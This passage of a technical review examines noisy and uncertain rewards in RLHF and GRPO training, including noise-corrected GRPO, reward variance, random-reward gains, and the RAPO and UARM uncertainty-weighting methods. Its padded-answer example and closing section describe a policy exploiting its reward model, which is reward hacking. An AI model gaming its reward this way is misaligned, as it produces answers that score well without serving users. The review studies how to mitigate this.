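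A third experiment shows how an evaluator that cannot produce ties can change the training mixture. Raj and colleagues took 70% of their prompts from tasks scored by the judge and 30% from mathematics and multiple-choice questions with answers a program could check. They discarded and replaced groups in which all rewards were equal, because there was nothing to learn from them. This removed 35–49% of the groups with checkable answers, in which the policy had solved or failed the question every time. It removed none of the judge's groups, because the judge always had to prefer one answer. As a result, the intended 70:30 mixture became roughly 80:20.

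### Right-or-wrong rewards with errors

Even a reward of 1 or 0 can be wrong, for example when a program fails to recognise a correct answer in an unusual format. *Noise-corrected GRPO* describes such errors with two rates: ρ⁺, the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ⁻, the chance that a correct answer fails. If the policy is right with probability p, the share of answers that pass is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) p

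The recorded rewards therefore reflect only a fraction, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, of any true improvement in the policy. With error rates of 10% and 20%, this fraction is 0.7. As long as it is above zero, the policy still improves on the reference policy. However, the paper proves that under a fixed KL penalty, training settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards.

The same error rates do more damage on some questions than on others. If the policy solves a question half the time, correctness explains about 49% of the variance in recorded rewards. If it solves a question only 2% of the time, correctness explains under 10%, and about six out of seven passing answers are wrong. Ordinary GRPO gives both questions the same weight. The extra weight that Liu and colleagues identified for very hard questions therefore goes to the questions where passing answers are least likely to be correct.

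*Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the two error rates on a labelled sample and replaces each recorded reward with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

With rates of 10% and 20%, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14, which on average equal the true reward. But the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, and GRPO undoes this when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The researchers therefore apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of error-free rewards.

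In one test they corrupted the rewards for school mathematics problems on purpose and trained with Dr. GRPO:

| Model | Error rates (ρ⁺, ρ⁻) | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

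Noise causes large losses, up to 31 points, but the gains from the correction are harder to interpret. The experiments use one pair of error rates for all prompts, so under Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same constant, 1.43 in the milder case and 10 in the more severe one. This constant contains no information about which rewards are wrong, and applying it has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. That would also explain how the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on clean rewards, which the paper attributes to regularisation. A run with clean rewards and the same multiplier would show which explanation is right.

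The tests of standard GRPO raise a different problem. Here the rewards came from existing reward models with estimated error rates, and the policy was Qwen3-0.6B:

| Reward model | No correction | Rewards corrected | Rewards and divisor corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

By the paper's own argument, correcting the rewards alone changes nothing in standard GRPO, so the first two columns describe the same method. If the code followed the formulas, the 3.7-point gap between them is chance variation between runs, and it is larger than either gain in the last column over the first. The low figure of 72.8%, which the paper takes as confirmation that correcting the rewards is not enough, would then be due to chance.

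Like rDPO, correcting the divisor restores the right signal on average but also enlarges the errors. For the question that the policy solves 2% of the time, the estimated standard deviation of the true rewards is 0.14, compared with 0.45 for the corrected rewards. Dividing by the smaller number gives the advantages a standard deviation of 3.2 instead of 1.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

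A small spread in rewards doesn't always mean that the answers are equally good. A reward model may rank them correctly but score them too close together, and then dividing by the spread is useful.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training without such a division can be very slow, however accurate the reward model is. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers the policy is likely to give. The time that training needs to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

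(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

When the reward variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times as long. Low variance flattens the objective because moving probability from one answer to another barely changes the expected reward. Razin and colleagues also show that the slope cannot grow quickly enough during training to make up for the slow start.

High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. In a second theorem, training with a perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost all pairs wrongly raises it faster. With 100 possible answers, the second model's accuracy can be as low as 2%, which is the accuracy of a model that correctly places one answer above all the others and gets every remaining pair wrong. Such a model could still train a policy well if that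 one answer is excellent and scores far above the rest.

In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a substitute reward model could produce a better policy than training on the true reward, if the substitute had a higher reward variance. Their theory leaves out the noise from sampling a few answers at a time, and the second theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer.

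Whether dividing by the standard deviation is right depends on why one group's rewards (0.45, 0.5 and 0.55) are closer together than another's (0, 0.5 and 1). If the reward model ranks the answers in both groups correctly but uses a narrower scale for the first, division rightly gives the groups equal weight. If the answers in the first group are actually equally good, division magnifies the reward model's error. The reward variance is the same in either case because it includes error. Adding random errors to a reward model would therefore raise its reward variance without making it more useful for training.

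*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also defends division, arguing from the local curvature of the objective that each prompt needs its own step size. However, one algorithm in the paper samples prompts in proportion to their estimated standard deviation and then divides by it. A prompt with a quarter of another's standard deviation gets updates of the same size but comes up a quarter as often, so over many batches its relative weight is about the same as without division.

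Removing the division by each group's standard deviation can also cause failures. *GDPO* (2026) reports on a small Qwen model trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. Averaged over five runs, standard GRPO produced the correct format 76.3% of the time, compared with 0% for GRPO without the division. Accuracy was similar, at 30.2% and 29.3%. Combining several rewards may therefore require some scaling, even if this division is a poor way to weight open-ended prompts.

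### Random rewards that improved a model

If rewards are random, the signal share is zero, but GRPO still gives full weight to every group with unequal rewards. *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, found that training on random rewards can still improve a model's accuracy. This was unexpected because a good answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a bad one, so the training should achieve nothing on average. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer mathematics competition.

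One explanation is clipping, which limits how far a single batch can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, which may help it with mathematics.

Another explanation is that the model had memorised the benchmark. When researchers showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

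*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination does not explain its results, because its training problems are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It finds that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads probability over different answers. *Checking the Checkers* also cites evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a signal and that stronger models outside the Qwen family can gain too. The review leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

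A model can gain 21 points without acquiring new mathematical ability. In tests by Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, the same Qwen model solved 50.6% of MATH-500 problems with its usual prompt template and 69.0% with no template. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, which suggests that random updates can reinforce useful behaviour the prompt has already elicited. A higher benchmark score after GRPO is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were accurate, unless the same training with random rewards does clearly worse.

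## Weighting rewards by their estimated uncertainty

Two recent methods estimate the uncertainty of each reward and let uncertain rewards move the policy less, whereas dropping GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does not separate reliable rewards from unreliable ones. RAPO (risk-aware policy optimisation) measures uncertainty by the disagreement between reward models. UARM (uncertainty-aware reward modelling) trains a single reward model to predict a range of scores. Both methods can help only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the rewards are wrong.

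### The risk of making a policy worse

Banerjee and colleagues define the risk of training as the probability that the trained policy's true average reward is no higher than the reference policy's. The randomness comes from the reward model, because another one trained in the same way would make different errors and so produce a different policy.

Their first example is a three-armed bandit, a toy problem with three options whose payoffs are uncertain. The options stand for three answers to one prompt, and the policy starts by choosing each equally often. The worst option also has by far the most uncertain reward estimate, so it often appears to be the best. Over simulated sets of estimates, a policy trained on the estimates alone did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time. A policy that also used the variances of the estimates did worse only 0.15% of the time. (The paper mentions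 1,000 simulated sets, and 0.15% of 1,000 is 1.5, so this figure must come from a formula or a larger sample.)

To see where the variances enter, suppose training changes the probability of answer i by dᵢ. According to the reward model, the policy gains Σ Rᵢdᵢ. If the reward errors are independent and have variances σᵢ², the error in this estimated gain has a variance of Σ σᵢ²dᵢ². A KL penalty takes no account of σᵢ². Banerjee and colleagues limit the error variance itself, and the best change is then proportional to the score

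S = (R − c) / σ²

c = Σ(R/σ²) / Σ(1/σ²)

The baseline c is the average of the prompt's rewards, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. This makes the changes in probability add up to zero.

Suppose three answers have rewards of 6, 5 and 3 and error variances of 9, 1 and 1. The weighted average c is 4.1, and the scores are 0.21, 0.89 and −1.11. Subtracting the plain average of 4.67 gives 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. Training on the scores instead of these plain differences changes the most favoured answer from the first to the second.

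Coste and colleagues' variance penalty lowers every uncertain reward, so training discourages an uncertain answer with a low reward even more strongly. RAPO instead moves the scores of uncertain answers towards zero, lowering positive scores and raising negative ones.

The optimality theorem covers every rule that limits the policy's movement by a weighted sum of squared changes in probability. If the reward errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a known covariance, weighting by that covariance, including the correlations between errors on different answers, gives the lowest risk. The theorem applies only to steps small enough that no answer's probability reaches zero.

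### Simulations with known variances

Banerjee and colleagues checked the theorem on larger simulated problems. With 100 answers and a uniform starting policy, the risk was 19.0% without variance information and 6.7% with it. A weak variance penalty (λ = 0.1) gave 19.8%, and a penalty ten times as strong gave 33.0%.

The benefit depends on how unequal the variances are. In another set of simulations, weighting made no difference when all answers had the same variance. When the largest variance could be 50 times the smallest, weighting reduced the risk from 3.4% to 0.8%. These figures assume the variances are known exactly. With variances estimated from 20 reward models, the risk was 1.0%, and with five models it was 2.3%. With three models it was 5.2%, which is worse than ignoring uncertainty.

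Language models do not satisfy the theorem's condition on step size, because the probability of a whole answer is so tiny that the permitted step is too small for a computer to represent. RAPO therefore puts S in place of the reward and keeps PPO's ordinary KL penalty. To measure how far this falls short of the theoretical optimum, Banerjee and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and solved the restricted problem exactly. When the most likely answer was 20 times as probable as the least likely one, the risk was 31.8% for ordinary rewards with a KL penalty, 27.3% for RAPO and 23.4% for the optimum.

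### RAPO with PPO

For the training experiments, Banerjee and colleagues put 20 scoring heads on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on about 9,700 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for testing RLHF methods. Each PPO run used one head as the reward and estimated the variance from the other 19, so the variance estimate was separate from the score it weighted. A separate AlpacaFarm reward model supplied the gold reward.

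The table shows how often the trained policy scored no higher than the reference policy on the gold reward. Each column gives results for the last saved version of each policy within a given KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Policy and method | KL 0.5 | KL 1 | KL 2 | KL 4 | KL 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain PPO | 27.7% | 36.3% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance penalty | 26.7% | 33.8% | 46.2% | 53.5% | 62.3% |
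| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B, plain PPO | 15.5% | 16.2% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance penalty | 15.7% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 16.3% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 24.7% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO's advantage is large at every distance from the reference policy. On Pythia-1.4B, it is negligible close to the reference policy and grows as the policy moves away. The variance penalty performs about the same as plain PPO on both models.

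The number of runs behind these figures is unclear. Banerjee and colleagues report 18 to 20 runs per method for Qwen in their text, but 60 to 69 in their table of run counts. Neither count can produce all the published percentages. At a KL of 1, for example, 22 failures in 62 runs would be 35.5% and 23 would be 37.1%, but the published figure is 36.3%. The 20 heads also share a backbone and training data, so runs with different heads are not independent tests. The gap between 64.3% and 4.7% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gaps on Pythia could be.

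The rewards were also very weak. On held-out pairs, the heads scored the preferred answer higher 58.6% of the time on average, and their average loss was 0.68, compared with 0.693 for guessing. A method that relies less on the rewards can therefore help more here than it would with an accurate reward model. The gold reward model comes from the same toolkit as the training comparisons, so it may share some of the heads' mistakes. Risk measures only whether a policy improved, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one.

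A test with smaller ensembles is hard to interpret because risk rose even for plain PPO, which uses only one head and no variance. With five heads instead of 20, RAPO's risk on Qwen rose to between 14% and 22%, while plain PPO's rose from 27.7% to 48.2% at the smallest distance. Either the rewards themselves must have changed with the size of the ensemble, or the runs differed in some other way. RAPO's risk remained far lower than plain PPO's at every ensemble size, but its increase with five heads cannot be attributed to noisier variance estimates alone.

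### An offset that does not cancel

RAPO estimates a variance for each answer's score but ignores the correlations between errors. Banerjee and colleagues' earlier measurements suggest these correlations matter, because most of the disagreement between their ten reward models was an offset that cancels when two answers are compared.

Suppose the offset has a variance of 4, and the errors specific to two answers have variances of 0.1 and 1. Since the offset cancels, the theorem would give the first answer ten times the weight of the second. RAPO divides by the total variances, 4.1 and 5, so it gives the first answer only about 1.2 times the weight. On RewardBench, dividing by the score variance would give chat prompts slightly more weight than reasoning prompts, although the gaps varied far more across the ten models in chat.

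*RewardUQ* partially remedies this by adding a term to its ensembles' training loss that keeps each model's rewards centred around zero, so that offsets don't inflate the disagreement between models. The training procedure that Banerjee and colleagues describe has no such term.

The baseline c also differs between theory and practice. The PPO runs drew one answer per prompt, so c would equal that answer's reward and the score would be zero. Banerjee and colleagues therefore used one baseline for each batch of prompts. They acknowledge that this matches the intended baseline only if rewards and variances are similar across the batch, and that sampling several answers per prompt would solve the problem but require proportionally more computation. GRPO already samples several answers per prompt, so it could use the original formula.

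### An outlier in a group of four

UARM is designed for GRPO. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief and practical tip. One answer is short and useful, and the reward model scores it 8.0. Another is padded with repetition and bold type, and scores 20.0. The group's mean is 9.0 and its standard deviation is about 6.6, so the advantages are

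padded answer: (20.0 − 9.0) / 6.6 = +1.66

good answer: (8.0 − 9.0) / 6.6 = −0.15

Training therefore makes the padded answer more likely and the good one slightly less likely. Without the padded answer, the good answer would have scored highest in the group, so one mistaken reward changed the good answer's advantage from positive to negative.

UARM needs a way to detect that the score of 20.0 is doubtful. Pan and colleagues reject ensembles as too resource-intensive for large models and instead train the reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating an answer would get. If the 90% quantile is 4, for example, the model predicts that nine out of ten ratings will be 4 or lower. The training loss for this quantile adds 0.9 for each point by which the prediction is too low and 0.1 for each point by which it is too high, so the loss is smallest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction.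 UARM uses the predicted median as the reward.

### Calibrating the intervals

A reward model's quantiles may be too close together, which would make it overconfident. Conformal prediction corrects for this by checking the predictions against examples that the model didn't train on. Pan and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data for this.

Suppose the model predicts quantiles of 1, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5 for an answer. These form the edges of four bins, each with a predicted probability of 25%. If the actual rating is 4.5, it falls outside both the shortest single bin and the shortest pair of neighbouring bins, from 3 to 4. The shortest run of three bins, from 3 to 5, contains it, so this answer gets a count of three.

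Pan and colleagues calculate this count for every answer in the calibration set and choose the smallest count that is large enough for about 90% of them. With 999 calibration answers, this is the 900th smallest count. If the chosen count is three, the interval for any new answer is its shortest run of three neighbouring bins, so an answer with widely spaced quantiles gets a wide interval.

The resulting intervals contain the true rating at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new answers are statistically similar to the calibration answers. This guarantee would allow 99% coverage on easy answers and 50% on difficult ones, but weighting individual rewards requires coverage of about 90% for each kind of answer. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches this level for each kind as the data grow, if the model learns the true quantiles and the distribution of ratings for each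 answer has a single peak. Ratings from two opposing camps of annotators would violate the last condition.

### Turning intervals into advantages

UARM converts the width of each interval into an error variance. It then subtracts the average error variance from the variance of the group's rewards, which leaves an estimate of the variance of true values, V. The new advantage is

A = V / (V + error variance) × (r − group mean) / √V

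The first factor is close to 1 for reliable rewards and close to 0 for very uncertain ones. If the subtraction gives a negative number, UARM sets V to a small positive constant.

To show the effect on the example, we assume an error variance of 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. The published advantages imply that the two remaining answers scored roughly 5.4 and 2.6. The last column applies RAPO's formula to the same group, and only the relative sizes within that column matter.

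| Answer | Reward | Error variance | GRPO | UARM | RAPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 20.0 | 100 | +1.66 | +0.40 | +0.15 |
| Good | 8.0 | 1 | −0.15 | −0.22 | +2.62 |
| Third | 5.4 | 1 | −0.54 | −0.80 | +0.02 |
| Fourth | 2.6 | 1 | −0.97 | −1.42 | −2.78 |

UARM reduces the padded answer's advantage by three quarters but makes the good answer's advantage more negative. The padded answer still counts fully towards the group mean of 9.0, so the good answer's reward of 8.0 is below average, and dividing by the smaller √V magnifies the difference. In RAPO, the padded answer hardly affects the weighted mean, which is 5.4, and the good answer is reinforced most strongly. Using a weighted mean in UARM would therefore correct the good answer's negative advantage as well.

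UARM does more to correct the equal weighting of prompts. If all answers to a prompt have the same error variance, the formula multiplies GRPO's advantages by the square root of the signal share. This multiplier differs from prompt to prompt, although Pan and colleagues describe this case as a return to standard GRPO. It is 0.97 for a prompt with a signal share of 94% and 0.20 for one with a signal share of 4%, so the second prompt, whose rewards are mostly error, has about a fifth of the influence of the first.

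The published conversion from interval width to error variance appears to contain a mistake. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645, which gives two standard deviations instead of one and makes the error variance four times too large. With accurate intervals, the estimated error variance would exceed the total reward variance on every prompt with a signal share below 75%, and UARM would reduce nearly all of that prompt's advantages to zero. Dividing the half-width by 1.645 would avoid this, and their code may already do so.

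### Results on three datasets

Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on three datasets. It predicted helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer, overall scores on UltraFeedback, and the severity of harm in answers on PKU-SafeRLHF. For each method, they ranked the test answers by the method's own uncertainty estimates and measured its errors on the more certain half. For the baseline, a model without uncertainty estimates, they used randomly chosen halves. R² is the share of variance in the true ratings that the predictions explain.

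| Dataset | R², random half | R², best of the other methods | R², UARM | Squared error, random half | Squared error, UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 | 0.611 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 | 1.481 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.173 | 0.013 |

UARM had the best result on all three datasets, though its lead over the strongest alternative was small on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Some of the fall in squared error comes from choosing answers whose ratings vary less. On UltraFeedback, the published figures imply a rating variance of about 3.4 in the random half and 1.9 in UARM's half. The higher R² shows that lower variance doesn't explain the whole fall.

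The test could also favour a method with more accurate predictions, even if its uncertainty estimates were no better, because each method uses its own predictions as well as its own ranking. Comparing UARM's errors on its certain half with those on its uncertain half would isolate the quality of the ranking.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but all of these results concern predictions on existing answers. They report no policy trained with UARM and, in discussing limitations, leave such tests to future work. The padded-answer example therefore explains why the method might help but is not evidence that it does.

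### Does the uncertainty point to the errors?

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) had earlier measured the link between uncertainty and error directly, using ensembles trained to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model but had different final layers and were trained on different samples of the data. So that the correct answers would be known exactly, Gleave and Irving first trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained the ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and compared the members' disagreement on each pair of summaries with the ensemble's error.

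The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. If both quantities behave like correlated normal variables after ranking, a correlation of 0.36 means the more uncertain of two comparisons has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This weak signal was of little practical use. Gleave and Irving used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, each time picking the one out of 16 on which its members disagreed most. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. When it predicted a 70% chance that people would prefer a summary, they did so about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated on average and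 still be poor at identifying which of its predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they came from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that separately pretrained models caught more of each other's errors. Gleave and Irving's experiment used models of at most 1.3 billion parameters and only one task, so the figure of 0.36 may not apply to current reward models. But RAPO's heads can differ even less, since they share every layer except the last.

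*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty, using newer models of up to 32 billion parameters. The first was an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, and the second was an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters. The third switched off random parts of a DPO-trained model and measured how much its implied rewards changed. The fourth fitted a single linear head and calculated which other weights would fit the training data about as well.

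Each method gives every answer an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. For example, if the intervals are 2 to 4 and 0.5 to 1.5, the method confidently predicts that people prefer the first answer. If they preferred the second, this is a confident error. The ranking score credits confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors.

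No method was consistently best. The size of the language model and its starting point mattered more than the choice of method, and models already trained as reward models did better than general ones. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. Scaling up a reward model therefore doesn't remove confident errors, which weighting by uncertainty would miss.

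The researchers deliberately left policy training out of the comparison, arguing that the many other influences on reinforcement learning would obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Banerjee and colleagues' PPO results show a lower risk of making the policy worse, but they did not directly test whether high variance identified the incorrect rewards.

### Confident errors, divided opinions and new answers

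Uncertainty weighting can increase the damage from an error that all reward models share. If every head overrates numbered lists by one point and the heads agree closely, the estimated variance is small and RAPO gives the mistaken rewards extra weight. A variance of 0.1 gives the error ten times the weight that a variance of 1 would. Banerjee and colleagues limit this extra weight by raising the smallest variances to the tenth percentile of recent values. This stops rewards with near-zero variance from dominating a batch, but it doesn't reveal the shared error. Gleave and Irving proposed training several language models from scratch, or building uncertainty into pretraining, and both take much more compute than adding heads.

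Weighting can also reduce the influence of prompts on which people disagree for good reasons. UARM's intervals cover the range of ratings that people might give, so they are wide when tastes differ. If half of the annotators rate a long answer about necklaces 1 and the other half rate it 5, the interval spans most of the scale and the answer has little influence on training. Low influence is right for the colours of the rainbow, where the answers are equally good, but for the necklaces it leaves the policy with whatever mixture of long and short answers it had before. This may be better than always giving the majority's choice, but the policy doesn't learn to ask the user or to adapt to a stated preference. Banerjee and colleagues likewise count diversity of opinion as a source of noise in rewards collected as absolute scores.

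RAPO responds differently to divided annotators because its variance measures disagreement between models. Ten models trained on evenly split votes may all learn the average of the opposing views and give both answers the same reward. The models would then agree, so the reward would appear certain even though the annotators were divided. Neither paper tests its method separately on pairs with diverging preferences.

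Finally, a policy in training produces answers unlike those used for calibration. Text like the padded answer that scored 20.0 becomes common when a policy exploits its reward model, but it may be rare in a dataset collected beforehand. The 90% guarantee doesn't cover such answers, so their intervals could be too narrow just when developers need a warning. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift of this kind could make the intervals unreliable, and plan to recalibrate during training. That would require new trustworthy ratings of the policy's latest answers, which developers could also use to retrain the reward model.
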